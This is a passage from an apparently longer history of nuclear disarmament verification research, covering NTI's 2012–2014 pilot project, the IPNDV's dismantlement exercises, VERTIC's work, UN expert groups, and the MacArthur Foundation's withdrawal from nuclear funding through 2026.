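While Britain and Norway were still improving their information barrier, NTI set out to bring more countries into the same kind of research. In 2012 it began the Verification Pilot Project, a two-year study that followed up its 2010 book *Cultivating Confidence*. Five months after NTI published the results, the US State Department announced the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), with NTI as its partner. By the end of 2019 more than 25 countries had taken part, though neither Russia nor China had become a full member.

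### How NTI organized the study

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) began by involving the governments that would have to use the results. According to its overview of the project, senior officials from the US Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and from Norway, Sweden and Britain, helped choose the study's questions. One was Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department, who had been the chief American negotiator of New START.

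NTI then recruited more than 40 technical and policy experts from a dozen countries and divided them into three working groups. The experts included scientists from American weapons laboratories and Britain's AWE, an IAEA section head, and specialists from Russia, India and Jordan. Serving officials worked with people from private organizations. The group on building capacity, for example, included a director from the State Department's verification bureau and Andreas Persbo, who by then ran VERTIC.

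NTI did not ask members to endorse every finding, and it listed their employers only for identification. Officials could therefore discuss an idea without committing their governments to it, but readers cannot tell who supported which recommendation. A US national laboratory reviewed the work for classified information before NTI released it.

### What the working groups recommended

One group studied how states could declare their warheads and nuclear materials, and let others check the declarations, without revealing secrets. Besides the three opening totals, it wanted inspectors to give each warhead a unique identity, to prevent double counting, and to track it until the host had irreversibly dismantled it.

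Information barriers were the weakest part of this plan. Foreign specialists had watched such devices measure classified warhead parts, but had never been able to confirm that the devices' readings were genuine. The group therefore made joint research on this problem a priority, and also proposed an international study of warhead containers. Corey Hinderstein, who led the project for NTI, explained in an interview with Jacobson and Bradley (2014), *Int'l Community Needs to Do More To Strengthen Nuclear Verification*, that a detector's reading depends on how far the object is from the container wall and on what fills the space between them. If states agreed on a standard container, inspectors could calibrate their instruments once.

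The group recommended more work on nuclear archaeology, which means estimating past production of plutonium and uranium from physical evidence. In a reactor built with graphite blocks, the neutrons that create plutonium also alter tiny impurities in the graphite. Scientists can measure the isotopes of those impurities to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made in its lifetime, then compare the estimate with the official records. The method was well established for graphite reactors, but researchers still had to develop equivalents for heavy-water reactors and enrichment plants.

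The group asked states to take samples before demolishing old plants and to record interviews with former staff. This was perhaps the most urgent advice in the project, because demolition was under way.

Hinderstein chaired the group on "societal verification", the use of information from the public and outside experts to help judge whether a state is complying with a treaty. In a scenario the group imagined, a blogger posts a commercial satellite image of an unexplained building. Engineers, linguists and regional specialists work together to figure out what the building might be, while government analysts study the same site with secret sources. VERTIC had done something similar by hand when it predicted the Chinese test in 1993.

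The group mainly recommended that governments set up regular channels for such work, decide which agency should handle it, and write rules on privacy. It considered these organizational problems harder than the technical ones. One problem was that a government could plant false images. Another was that experts might want to stay anonymous when officials needed to check who they were. Officials might also reach a secret conclusion that contradicted the public one, and the group thought no government was ready for this.

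The experts on capacity began with the shortage of people who could verify nuclear reductions. Only the United States and Russia had long experience of this work. Sam Nunn wrote in his foreword that if the countries of the Middle East agreed tomorrow on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, none of them would be able to verify it. But many countries had more relevant skills than they realized. NTI's *Building Global Capacity* (2014) gives nuclear medicine and satellite data analysis as examples. These countries lacked a program to apply such skills to arms control.

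The group advised each interested state to create such a program under one lead agency. It also proposed that states develop and test equipment together and run a mock inspector course modeled on New START. The group did not expect every country to join, because many would be satisfied if countries they trusted did the checking.

All three groups wanted more states to take part in verification. NTI made this its central proposal, calling for an international initiative that would start work before there was a treaty. NTI modeled the initiative on the Group of Scientific Experts, which had begun preparing for the test ban in 1976, but wanted a broader membership because the rules for protecting secrets would matter as much as the instruments.

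Hinderstein used the test ban to argue that verification could advance negotiations. She told Jacobson and Bradley that negotiators agreed to ban even the smallest explosions because scientists said they could verify such a ban. The history supports a weaker claim, that scientists had shown the monitoring system was likely to miss only very small tests and governments accepted that risk.

### Who had the idea first?

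NTI published its reports in July 2014. In October, Hinderstein presented them at a State Department briefing at the United Nations in New York. On December 4, Gottemoeller announced the IPNDV in Prague. NTI said the same day that the announcement "sets into motion the key recommendation" of its study. Three NTI staff members, Rioux-Lefebvre, Newman and Bieniawski (2017), went further in *Progress Under the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, where they quoted NTI's recommendation and wrote that the partnership was established "as a result".

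IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) gives NTI less credit than NTI's press release did. According to the report, State Department officials began planning an informal group of countries in the second half of 2013, at least six months before NTI published its recommendation. The two efforts "developed independently" until they converged in 2014. NTI holds the copyright on the report, so it published this account itself. *IPNDV in the context of the upcoming NPT RevCon* (Bednarek 2020), written by an NTI program officer, also traced the partnership to "independent efforts" by NTI and the State Department.

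The two efforts were probably connected. Gottemoeller had advised NTI's project from the beginning, and State Department employees sat in two of its working groups. By late 2013 the project was well past its halfway point. Officials may have taken the idea from NTI's meetings back to the department, or they may have brought it to the meetings. The published accounts do not show which. The plan existed before the July 2014 reports, so they cannot have started it, but the discussions behind them may have influenced it.

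The State Department also had diplomatic reasons to act. The NPT parties would hold their next review conference in the spring of 2015, and many non-nuclear-weapon states were frustrated with the pace of disarmament. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that the Prague announcement came days before a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The United States had stayed away from the two earlier conferences on the subject but planned to attend this one. A research partnership gave American diplomats something to offer these countries, much as the program with Norway had done for Britain.

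The State Department would therefore likely have tried something similar without NTI. NTI's study gave the officials a worked-out list of problems, and its staff were ready to help run the partnership immediately. This probably made the IPNDV quicker to start and easier to sustain.

### What each partner supplied

A State Department official told Morley (*State Dept., NTI Partner on Verification*, 2015) that the department had never before joined with an outside organization to draw on this range of expertise from non-nuclear-weapon states. NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing, called the arrangement "track 1.5", a cross between official talks and unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call track two.

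NTI did much of the work to keep the partnership going. Andrew Newman, who had managed the capacity group in the pilot project, became one of the partnership's executive secretaries. NTI staff helped recruit countries and plan the first meeting. They later built the partnership's website and collected more than 200 documents on verification, some of them newly declassified. They also prepared a questionnaire to find out what each country could already do.

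The answers showed that most of the countries could measure nuclear material, and that most trained people for international inspection bodies. But few had equipment ready for monitoring stored weapons or confirming that an object was a warhead. The countries were also short of expertise in seals, satellite imagery and statistics. Few countries outside the nuclear-weapon states offered courses on verification policy.

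NTI also contributed money, but the amount is unclear. Gottemoeller promised "intellectual energy and resources" from NTI without giving a figure. Governments shared the other costs. After the Washington meeting, Norway, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Argentina hosted the main meetings of the first phase, and Germany hosted a meeting of the working groups.

Only the State Department could formally invite other governments. NTI had persuaded individual officials to join a study, but it could not get two dozen ministries to appoint experts and keep sending them to meetings for years. More than 25 countries sent officials to the first meeting, in Washington on March 19 and 20, 2015, and 23 of them were non-nuclear-weapon states, according to NTI's *More than 25 States Attend Inaugural Meeting of International Partnership*. The department could also bring in American weapons laboratories,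 and it co-chaired the working group on technology with Sweden.

In return, NTI gave up control of the agenda. At a meeting in Oslo in November 2015, the governments decided to spend the first phase on the dismantlement of a single warhead. They did not take up baseline declarations, the subject of NTI's largest working group, until 2018, and neither phase had a working group on societal verification. The partnership did adopt the aim of building capacity in more countries. The governments also agreed that the partnership would not negotiate treaties or settle political arguments about disarmament, which made it easier for countries with very different views to join.

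### Fourteen steps

In its first phase, from 2015 to 2017, the partnership divided the end of a warhead's life into fourteen steps. It concentrated on steps 6 to 10, which take place inside a dismantlement plant.

| Step | What the host does | What inspectors would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Removes the weapon from its missile or aircraft and stores it at the base | Left for the second phase |
| 3–5 | Moves it to long-term storage, then to the dismantlement plant | Left for the second phase |
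| 6 | Stores it at the plant | Check seals and records, and measure the container for nuclear material and explosives |
| 7 | Moves it to the dismantlement area | Recheck the seals on arrival |
| 8 | Takes it apart out of sight | Search the area before and after, watch the exits, and measure the containers that come out |
| 9 | Moves the parts to a store | Recheck the seals |
| 10 | Stores the parts at the plant | Monitor the store and repeat the measurements from time to time |
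| 11–12 | Moves the parts to monitored storage elsewhere | Left for the second phase |
| 13–14 | Moves the parts again and disposes of them | Left for the second phase |

Inspectors would see only sealed containers, not the weapon being taken apart, so they would have to reason by elimination, as the British team had done in Norway in 2009. The partnership's members learned directly from that work, visiting the Norwegian institute where much of it had taken place. They also heard briefings on the earlier research by the United States, Russia and the IAEA.

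Three working groups wrote more than 50 papers between them. The Netherlands and Britain led the group on what inspectors need to establish, and Australia and Poland led the group on inspections. Sweden and the United States led the third, which reviewed the available technology. It found that inspectors could confirm plutonium in a closed container more easily than uranium. Highly enriched uranium emits few neutrons, and metal around it can absorb its weaker gamma rays.

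Explosives were even harder to detect. A warhead uses conventional explosive to compress its core, so inspectors who find both explosive and nuclear material in one container have better evidence that it holds a weapon. If they later find the two in separate containers, they have evidence that someone has taken the weapon apart. But the usual detectors cannot pick up the explosive because it is not radioactive, and the group knew of no proven way to detect it in a closed container without taking a swab or damaging something. The container's weight and center of gravity would also offer clues, but the host would probably classify both.

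The group also looked at templates. Inspectors would record the radiation from one warhead, with the record hidden behind an information barrier. The equipment would compare later warheads of the same type with this record and show only whether they matched. A template contains more detail than a simple test for plutonium, so it would be harder to pass off a lump of plutonium as a warhead. But the initialisation problem remains, because if the host supplied a fake for the original recording, every later fake would match it.

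At the end of 2017, the partnership concluded in a cautiously worded "key judgment" that technology and inspection procedures offered "a path forward that should make possible multilaterally monitored nuclear warhead dismantlement" while protecting secrets and safety. The evidence for this was thin, consisting of the papers and a one-day exercise in which participants talked through the steps. The partnership acknowledged in its report that nobody had yet proved the technical options in practical situations, and that inspectors could never be completely certain that no material had left the plant.

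The partnership had also assumed that the inspected state would cooperate fully, although the 2010 exercise in Britain had already shown that inspectors learn much less from a guarded host. Even a perfect inspection would cover only declared weapons. The working group on objectives pointed out that dismantling warheads leads to disarmament only if the state is not producing material for new ones.

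### The exercises of 2018 and 2019

The second phase ran from March 2018 to December 2019. New working groups worked on declarations, reductions in the number of weapons, and technology, and the partnership began testing its ideas.

At a meeting in London in December 2018, the group on declarations ran a table-top exercise based on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, under which states exchanged data on their tanks and aircraft and inspected one another's bases. Participants had to work out how inspectors would check a list of nuclear weapons at several sites. According to NTI's *IPNDV Experts Tackle 14 Steps of Disarmament Lifecycle, Test Theories and Methods*, they had trouble deciding how inspectors should choose undeclared sites for surprise visits and how inspectors could check warheads inside containers. A cheating state would exploit weaknesses in either area, and the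 group concluded that both needed more study.

During the same meeting, the participants visited RAF Honington, an air base in eastern England. The Quad, a smaller partnership of Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States, had held an exercise called LETTERPRESS there in 2017. The same four governments had advised NTI's pilot project.

The partnership also held five practical exercises and demonstrations, according to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. One was another table-top exercise, in Utrecht, on problems common to all fourteen steps. A Dutch research organization demonstrated ways to detect explosives. In September 2019 the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre tested methods for confirming whether a container held nuclear material. This was the first time the partnership had used real nuclear material.

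In December 2019, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories showed how muons could help detect uranium and plutonium inside a container. Muons are particles that form when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, and they pass through most objects. Uranium and plutonium deflect them more than lighter materials do, so detectors on either side of a container can reveal a dense object inside. The method needs no artificial source of radiation, which is an advantage near explosives. But it can also produce an image that would reveal a warhead's shape, so inspectors would still need an information barrier.

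The most complete test was NuDiVe, which France and Germany organized at the Jülich research center in Germany in September 2019. A host team pretended to dismantle a warhead in a radiation laboratory, while an inspector team tried to keep an unbroken chain of custody. Steinar Høibråten, the Norwegian scientist who had worked on the program with Britain and in NTI's pilot project, led an inspector team. According to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, he said that working in a real laboratory revealed problems nobody had foreseen at a desk, such as how to manage time. Another participant stressed how much trust the two sides needed. That lesson is useful for training, but it is also a warning, because inspections would matter most where trust was lowest.

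After the exercises, the partnership's main conclusion was still that countries could verify dismantlement together but would need to adapt the tools and procedures to each country's weapons program. The exercises showed that officials from nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states could carry out an inspection together without breaking the NPT. The exercises did not measure how often inspectors would catch a host trying to deceive them.

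The most lasting result of this work was the group of people it brought together. NTI (2020) reported that 89 representatives from 24 countries and the European Union met in Ottawa in December 2019 to finish the partnership's second phase. Leesa Duckworth, a specialist at an American national laboratory who had been in NTI's group on baseline declarations, was now working on declarations for the partnership. In 2014 NTI had asked for a lasting international community of verification experts, and five years later governments were paying many members of that community to attend.

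### The nuclear powers that stayed outside

The United States, Britain and France were full participants. China and Russia sent observers in the first phase but did not join the second, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were not on the first phase's list of participants.

Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists had anticipated this problem when the partnership began. He welcomed the partnership but told Morley that Chinese and Russian technical experts would eventually have to take part. He said China had always refused such exchanges between governments, arguing that the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first. Russia was also unwilling. It had seized Crimea in March 2014, four months before NTI published its reports, and Nunn acknowledged in his foreword that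 some people would think this a bad time for cooperation.

Russia's absence seriously limited the partnership because Russia and the United States together held more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. The partnership could learn what British, French and American officials would let inspectors see, but Russian and Chinese officials might have different secrets to protect and might reject the same procedures. NTI experts had argued that states are more likely to accept inspection equipment if they have helped to develop it. By that reasoning, Russia and China would have good reason to distrust whatever the partnership produced. In this respect the partnership was weaker than the information barrier project of 1996 to 2002, in which Russia had taken part.

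The membership nevertheless extended beyond American allies. Brazil, Indonesia, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Mexico took part in the first phase. South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all, did not participate, though NTI had hoped it would share its experience.

### VERTIC asks who would do the inspecting

VERTIC had started its own project on multilateral verification in 2011, before NTI's study began. It held the first meeting in South Africa with the Institute for Security Studies, a research organization based there. *Multilateral verification* (Cliff and Keir, 2012) set out plans for three meetings and a report in 2013. VERTIC later doubled the number of meetings.

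The IPNDV mainly studied what inspectors would do, while VERTIC wanted to know who they would work for. Cliff and Keir described several possible arrangements. Nuclear-weapon states could verify one another's reductions and either keep the results to themselves or share them with other countries. They could also inspect together with non-nuclear-weapon states, or non-nuclear-weapon states could do all the inspecting. VERTIC planned to examine what international system states could build over the next 10 to 20 years, and what a permanent inspectorate might look like by about 2023.

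Cliff and Keir thought there was a strong case for involving the IAEA. Its statute allows it to apply safeguards to an agreement if the parties ask. In the early 1990s it checked South Africa's disarmament, but only after the country had dismantled its weapons. It also held nearly 200 meetings with the United States and Russia on verifying material from weapons, but the three never published their full findings. The main difficulty is that most IAEA members are non-nuclear-weapon states, so its inspectors would face the NPT's restrictions on warhead secrets in full. During the IPNDV's first phase, its group on inspections avoided deciding whether to involve the IAEA by referring to an unnamed "verification entity".

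VERTIC drew heavily on what it had seen as an observer of the British and Norwegian exercises. It also shared people with NTI, including Persbo and Keir. Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, sat on VERTIC's board in 2012 and was NTI's vice chairman by 2014. This overlap helped ideas spread quickly, but it also means that when VERTIC and NTI reached similar conclusions, neither was an independent check on the other.

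### The first UN expert group

Norway, which had paid for VERTIC's research, also took the subject to the United Nations. In 2016 the General Assembly agreed to set up a group of governmental experts to consider how verification could help advance nuclear disarmament. The group met for three sessions in 2018 and 2019. Unlike the IPNDV after its first phase, it included experts from Russia and China.

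In April 2017, before the governmental experts had met, VERTIC held workshops in Vienna, for European states, and in Pretoria, for African states, on a proposal for a standing group of scientific experts on disarmament verification. According to VERTIC (2019), the standing group could begin work in the early 2020s, after the governmental experts had finished. The model was the group that prepared for the test ban, which NTI had also cited as a model in 2014. VERTIC's version would be closer to that model than the IPNDV was, because scientists would do continuous technical work for all states, whereas the IPNDV was open only to countries that chose to work with Washington.

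The governmental experts began with different ideas about the group's purpose, and they needed consensus to adopt a report. They could use the IPNDV's fourteen steps and the lessons of the British and Norwegian exercises, and people involved in the preparations had urged them not to repeat that work. Nongovernmental research therefore reached the UN mostly through governments that had taken part in it or paid for it. The group agreed on a report in 2019, but the report dealt with general principles and did not create the scientific body that VERTIC wanted. That December the General Assembly asked for a second group of governmental experts instead.

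## 2020–2026: treaties lapse and a major funder leaves

At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest private donors, decided to stop making nuclear grants. By the time its last projects closed in mid-2024, the treaties its grantees studied were also in trouble. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and in May the parties to the NPT failed to agree on a final document. Research on verifying disarmament continued, and governments, especially Germany's, paid for much of it.

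### Why MacArthur stopped

The MacArthur Foundation formally set up its nuclear program in 1984 to encourage research outside government. Over the next four decades it made nearly 2,000 grants worth about $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. One grant paid for Americans to travel on a Soviet warship that carried cruise missiles. The foundation dates the trip to 1987, but it was probably the Black Sea Experiment of 1989. John Holdren, then a MacArthur board member, doubted that anyone else would have funded it.

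In 2015 MacArthur made its nuclear program one of its "Big Bets", large programs with a time limit. By the end of 2020 it had given the field just over $100 million, according to Kalionzes and Schlater, two of the foundation's program officers. A strategy review then concluded that the program would not meet its ambitious goals in time. MacArthur committed a final $30 million, made its last grant decisions in June 2022 and scheduled the last payments for the end of 2023.

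The MacArthur Foundation publicly stresses that its Big Bets are temporary by design, but its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that the program ended earlier than originally planned.

This kind of time limit suits verification research badly. The scientists who prepared for the test ban worked for twenty years before states concluded a treaty. A donor that judges its program after six years will usually see reports and trained people, but no treaty. MacArthur's decision was still defensible, because the foundation had other causes to support, and more grants might have changed little if governments' policies were the main obstacle.

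### What the final grants achieved

MacArthur divided most of the last $30 million among four purposes. Its evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. They rated progress on a four-point scale that ranked "mixed" above "some".

| Purpose | Grants | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep established organizations going | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |
| Bring new people and groups into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
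| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Limit the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |

None of the four purposes was verification research, although the established organizations could spend their grants on it if they chose.

The "good" rating for those ten organizations reflects their efforts to raise money more than the security they achieved. All of them had sought funding elsewhere, but fewer than half had found any to replace MacArthur's, even though the evaluators counted any amount. Most still worried about whether they could go on working as before, and a couple thought that their organization or the whole field was in crisis.

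Grantees helped young people and people of color enter the field, and some of these newcomers found permanent jobs. But a few grantees noticed that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because funding was limited and working conditions were poor.

The evaluators also described weaknesses that had little to do with MacArthur's departure. The same people had led the field for decades, and most of the older organizations worked separately. These organizations had produced many publications but had not built public support for their policies.

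### How large was the loss?

Published estimates of what the field lost look inconsistent. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Alexandra Toma put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur provided about $15 million, or 32 percent. She used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors she had long worked with.

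Another estimate puts MacArthur's share at about 45 percent, which would be about $21 million a year out of Toma's total of $47 million. MacArthur's own figure of just over $100 million in six years averages about $17 million a year, or a little over a third of that total. The higher share could still be correct for a single year with several large grants, or for a narrower definition of nuclear funding, but a third fits the available numbers better as an average for the whole period.

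Toma also forecast a gap of only about $5 million a year, because she subtracted new money from the loss. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expected to give about $10 million a year through a new nuclear program. Carl Robichaud, who had managed nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, was one of its leaders. The calculation is:

$47 million − $15 million + $10 million = $42 million

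By this estimate the field would lose about 11 percent of its private funding. MacArthur's final program was still paying out about $10 million a year, so the gap would appear only after 2023. Toma warned that the result depended on whether other donors stayed and how much Longview actually gave. Her $47 million figure is for the field before MacArthur left, and the $42 million was a forecast.

Even if other donors had replaced the whole $15 million, the money might not have gone to the same organizations. MacArthur supported several groups that had few other major funders, and a new donor chooses grantees to suit its own strategy. Toma also worried that the remaining funders would have to choose between older nuclear work and emerging technologies, such as military uses of AI.

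MacArthur's terms also mattered, because it often gave money for several years and let the recipient decide how to use it. A verification group can use such a grant to keep a radiation specialist on staff between projects. A grant for one study pays the specialist only until the study ends, and the group may then lose someone it cannot easily replace.

Toma predicted with "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The foundation's evaluation gives her prediction only limited support, because it reports some departures but does not count them. Toma was also arguing for more donations, and a philanthropic fund helped pay for her paper.

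MacArthur's departure probably affected verification research less than other nuclear policy work. VERTIC, for example, already relied mainly on governments to fund its verification projects. The departure mainly narrowed the choice of funders, leaving groups with one fewer large foundation to approach when no government wanted to fund their research.

### Does the source of the money bias the research?

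In 2022, the political scientists Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas published a broader criticism, arguing that money from governments, arms firms and foundations biases research on nuclear policy. They examined who funded leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed people who had worked for the think tanks or managed grants. They concluded that donors with an interest in nuclear weapons limited analysts' intellectual freedom, partly because some analysts censored themselves.

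A donor can have this effect without editing any reports. It can fund some questions and not others. A director who depends on that donor may hire people whose views the donor will not object to, and an analyst may leave out a recommendation that could lose the group its next grant.

Interviews are a reasonable way to study such pressures, because an analyst's decision not to write a report leaves no published record. They are less useful for estimating how common the pressures are, because people with a bad experience may be readier to talk and current employees may be reluctant to criticize a funder. A donor may also choose a group because the two already agree, in which case the money rewards the group's opinion but did not create it.

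Toma argued for private funding the same year. She wrote that the US government was spending about $63 billion a year on nuclear weapons and that its goals could conflict with the interests of people elsewhere. She thought foundations could act as a check by paying for independent analysis. But foundations also have their own goals. MacArthur spent $4.3 million on projects meant to challenge deterrence theory, and a scholar who thought the theory was sound would have had little reason to apply.

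Verification research offers some evidence both for and against the view that funders determine findings. In two cases involving VERTIC, they did not. The British and Norwegian governments both funded VERTIC, yet it published criticisms of their joint exercises that the governments had left out of their own account. VERTIC's commission on the test ban relied partly on British and German money, and the National Academies, with a different sponsor, later reached much the same technical conclusion.

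Funders had more influence over which questions were studied. Britain paid for years of research on how to dismantle a warhead without saying under what conditions it would dismantle its own. Foreign ministries have little reason to fund a study of those conditions, however independent its author. For verification, Egeland and Pelopidas's argument is therefore most convincing when applied to the choice of questions. Having several funders of different kinds reduces the problem, which is one reason to regret MacArthur's exit.

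### New START expires

New START ended on February 5, 2026, and its inspections, data exchanges, notifications and regular consultations lost their legal basis. The president of the UN General Assembly observed that no binding limits applied to American and Russian strategic weapons for the first time since 1972 (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026). Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy warned in Fair Observer's *FO Talks* that planners without the information the treaty provided may assume the worst and build more weapons.

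President Trump did not want to extend the treaty. He wrote that day that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". A day later Thomas DiNanno, the US official in charge of arms control, told diplomats in Geneva that the United States could expand its forces if the president ordered it. The country had about 1,900 warheads and bombs in storage, according to The Cipher Brief's *After New START*.

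Earlier that week Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START and helped launch the IPNDV, testified to a Senate committee. She recommended separate talks with Russia and China, and said the priority with Russia should be a limit on all warheads, including those on short-range weapons. Inspectors could not verify such a limit by counting missiles. They would need ways to check declared warheads in storage, which NTI and the IPNDV had been studying. Such a treaty would be harder to verify than New START, and the end of New START removed the inspections that gave people practical experience.

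Gottemoeller had also taken part in unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts. She told the senators that the Chinese seemed interested in starting a conversation about nuclear risks and better communications, such as hotlines. Officially, China still refused to negotiate over its arsenal.

On November 19, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* described the language as modest and non-committal. It called an agreement to announce missile launches in advance one of the more feasible first steps. The United States and Russia already had such an agreement, as did China and Russia. A much more ambitious step would be for all three countries to stay voluntarily within New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers.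 China could probably accept that limit because it was unlikely to reach 700.

An agreement to announce launches needs little new verification, because satellites and radars can detect a large missile in flight. Under a voluntary limit without inspections, each country would have to count the others' missiles as best it could.

### A third NPT conference without agreement

The four-week NPT review conference in New York ended on May 22, 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft to the delegates because he knew they did not agree on it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on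 Iranian nuclear facilities.

This was the third review conference in a row to end without a final document. In 2015 the United States objected to plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. None of the three failed because of disagreement over how to verify disarmament, so better research on that subject could not have produced a final document.

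Flatoff and Kimball write that at the 2026 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove from the draft specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. At earlier conferences, joint verification research had given British and American diplomats something to offer the non-nuclear-weapon states. The next conference will take place in 2031.

Nuclear testing also became a subject of dispute again. The United States accused China of conducting a banned test in 2020. With Britain and France, it called for measures to better detect tests "of any yield". It also tried to remove support for the test ban treaty from the draft, but most other states insisted on keeping that support. An accusation about a test well below one kiloton is particularly hard to settle with public data.

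### The IPNDV after 2019

The partnership began its third phase during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its members moved their meetings online and ran two virtual exercises within a year, according to NTI. People can rehearse a negotiation or a records inspection online, but they cannot learn how long it takes to seal a door or move a detector.

France and Germany repeated NuDiVe, their 2019 exercise at Jülich, in April 2022, with 24 experts from the United States, France and nine other countries. One team acted as inspectors, another acted as the host, and a third evaluated them. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022), the exercise was meant to show that non-nuclear-weapon states could take part in verification without learning sensitive information. Irmgard Niemeyer, who led the project at Jülich, had represented Germany in the IPNDV since 2015.

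The exercise took place less than two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, so American and French experts were still working with non-nuclear-weapon states while talks with Russia were breaking down. It is less clear how large a part the State Department and NTI have played in the partnership since then. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a think tank, has urged governments to support the partnership and the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on the same subject. It did so through *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a project supported by the Swiss government.

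### Germany pays for research and a panel

Germany became one of the more consistent sponsors of this work. In April 2022 its research ministry began funding VeSPoTec, a consortium of engineers, physicists and social scientists. During its first four years the consortium analyzed existing nuclear verification systems and consulted practitioners, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Verification in a Complex and Unpredictable World*. According to India Education Diary's *RWTH*, the ministry provided €3.2 million for that period, or about €800,000 a year for the whole consortium.

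The German foreign ministry funds a separate group, the Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament Verification, or EXPAND. Forschungszentrum Jülich leads it. Its members come from research institutes in several countries but speak only for themselves. In *Advancing Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Westerich-Fellner describes the panel as independent and nongovernmental. Its members choose plausible future agreements, then work out which technologies could verify each one and what problems remain.

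This approach avoids starting from whatever detectors are available, a practice Norwegian scientists had criticized in Britain's early research. A treaty that limits stored warheads, for example, needs a way to choose which bunkers to inspect, and one that requires destroying warheads also needs a way to track their parts.

EXPAND introduced its work on May 12, 2026, at an event during the NPT conference. The German ambassador for disarmament opened the event and a Norwegian envoy closed it. The panel was to present six policy memos at the UN's Geneva headquarters on December 10, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

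Like VERTIC, the panel is independent in that a foreign ministry pays for its work but does not have to defend its conclusions. Germany also has an interest in verification. As a non-nuclear-weapon state, it has no warheads to declare, but it could send inspectors, and research gives its diplomats something practical to offer when the nuclear-weapon states will not negotiate. Norway had similar reasons for working with Britain in 2007.

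### VERTIC turns to irreversibility

VERTIC continued to work on disarmament in a group of institutions led by King's College London, with British and Norwegian support. The group studied irreversibility, which means making it difficult for a state to rebuild weapons it has given up. The NPT parties had called for irreversible disarmament in 2000, and VERTIC had published a paper on the idea in 2011.

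Irreversibility matters because dismantling a warhead does not destroy its plutonium. A state that keeps the plutonium, the factory and the trained staff may be able to build another weapon fairly quickly. One possible safeguard is to place the material under permanent IAEA inspection. Inspectors could not physically stop the state from taking it back, but they could detect this and perhaps give other countries time to respond.

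In the second half of 2022 VERTIC asked Mark Hibbs, a specialist on nuclear safeguards, to lead a workshop on this subject. It took place in London in February 2023. Two more meetings followed in the spring of 2024, one at Wilton Park in England and one in Vienna, held jointly with VeSPoTec (Hibbs 2024, *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*). About two dozen experts attended the meetings, and researchers from several countries were now involved in the question VERTIC had raised early on. Hibbs used the discussions in a journal article in October 2024.

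VERTIC's accounts for 2019–20 and the directory that listed its staff predate MacArthur's last payments, so they cannot show how the organization has fared since. NTI's founding pledge covered only its first five years and doesn't indicate its present budget. The best place to check each organization's current size is the accounts it must file every year, with the Charity Commission in Britain for VERTIC and with the US tax authorities for NTI.

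### The UN sets up a scientific group

The second UN group of governmental experts worked from 2021 to 2023. Before it met, the UN asked member states for their views on the first group's report. Australia replied that the IPNDV had shown how non-nuclear-weapon states could contribute, according to a UN collection of the replies.

The General Assembly then moved toward a more technical body, a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts. On December 24, 2024, it adopted a resolution on the group by 164 votes to 1, with one abstention (UN General Assembly, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2024). The resolution asked the Secretary-General to report on ways to set up the group (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2025). In the autumn of 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 170 to 2, with two abstentions, to establish it (James Martin Center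 for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

By October 2026 the UN had named 21 experts. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, said they would analyze possible approaches to nuclear verification, PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire* reported. He also argued that bad relations were no reason to stop, because governments had negotiated confidence-building measures in very unstable periods before.

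VERTIC's *Defining a group of scientific experts for disarmament verification* had proposed a similar body in May 2017, more than eight years before the UN group was created. VERTIC cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, as one precedent. The UN group's name is very similar to the one VERTIC proposed, but that does not prove that VERTIC's proposal led to it. Norway had pressed the subject at the UN for years, two groups of governmental experts had come first, and the scientists who prepared for the test ban were an obvious model.

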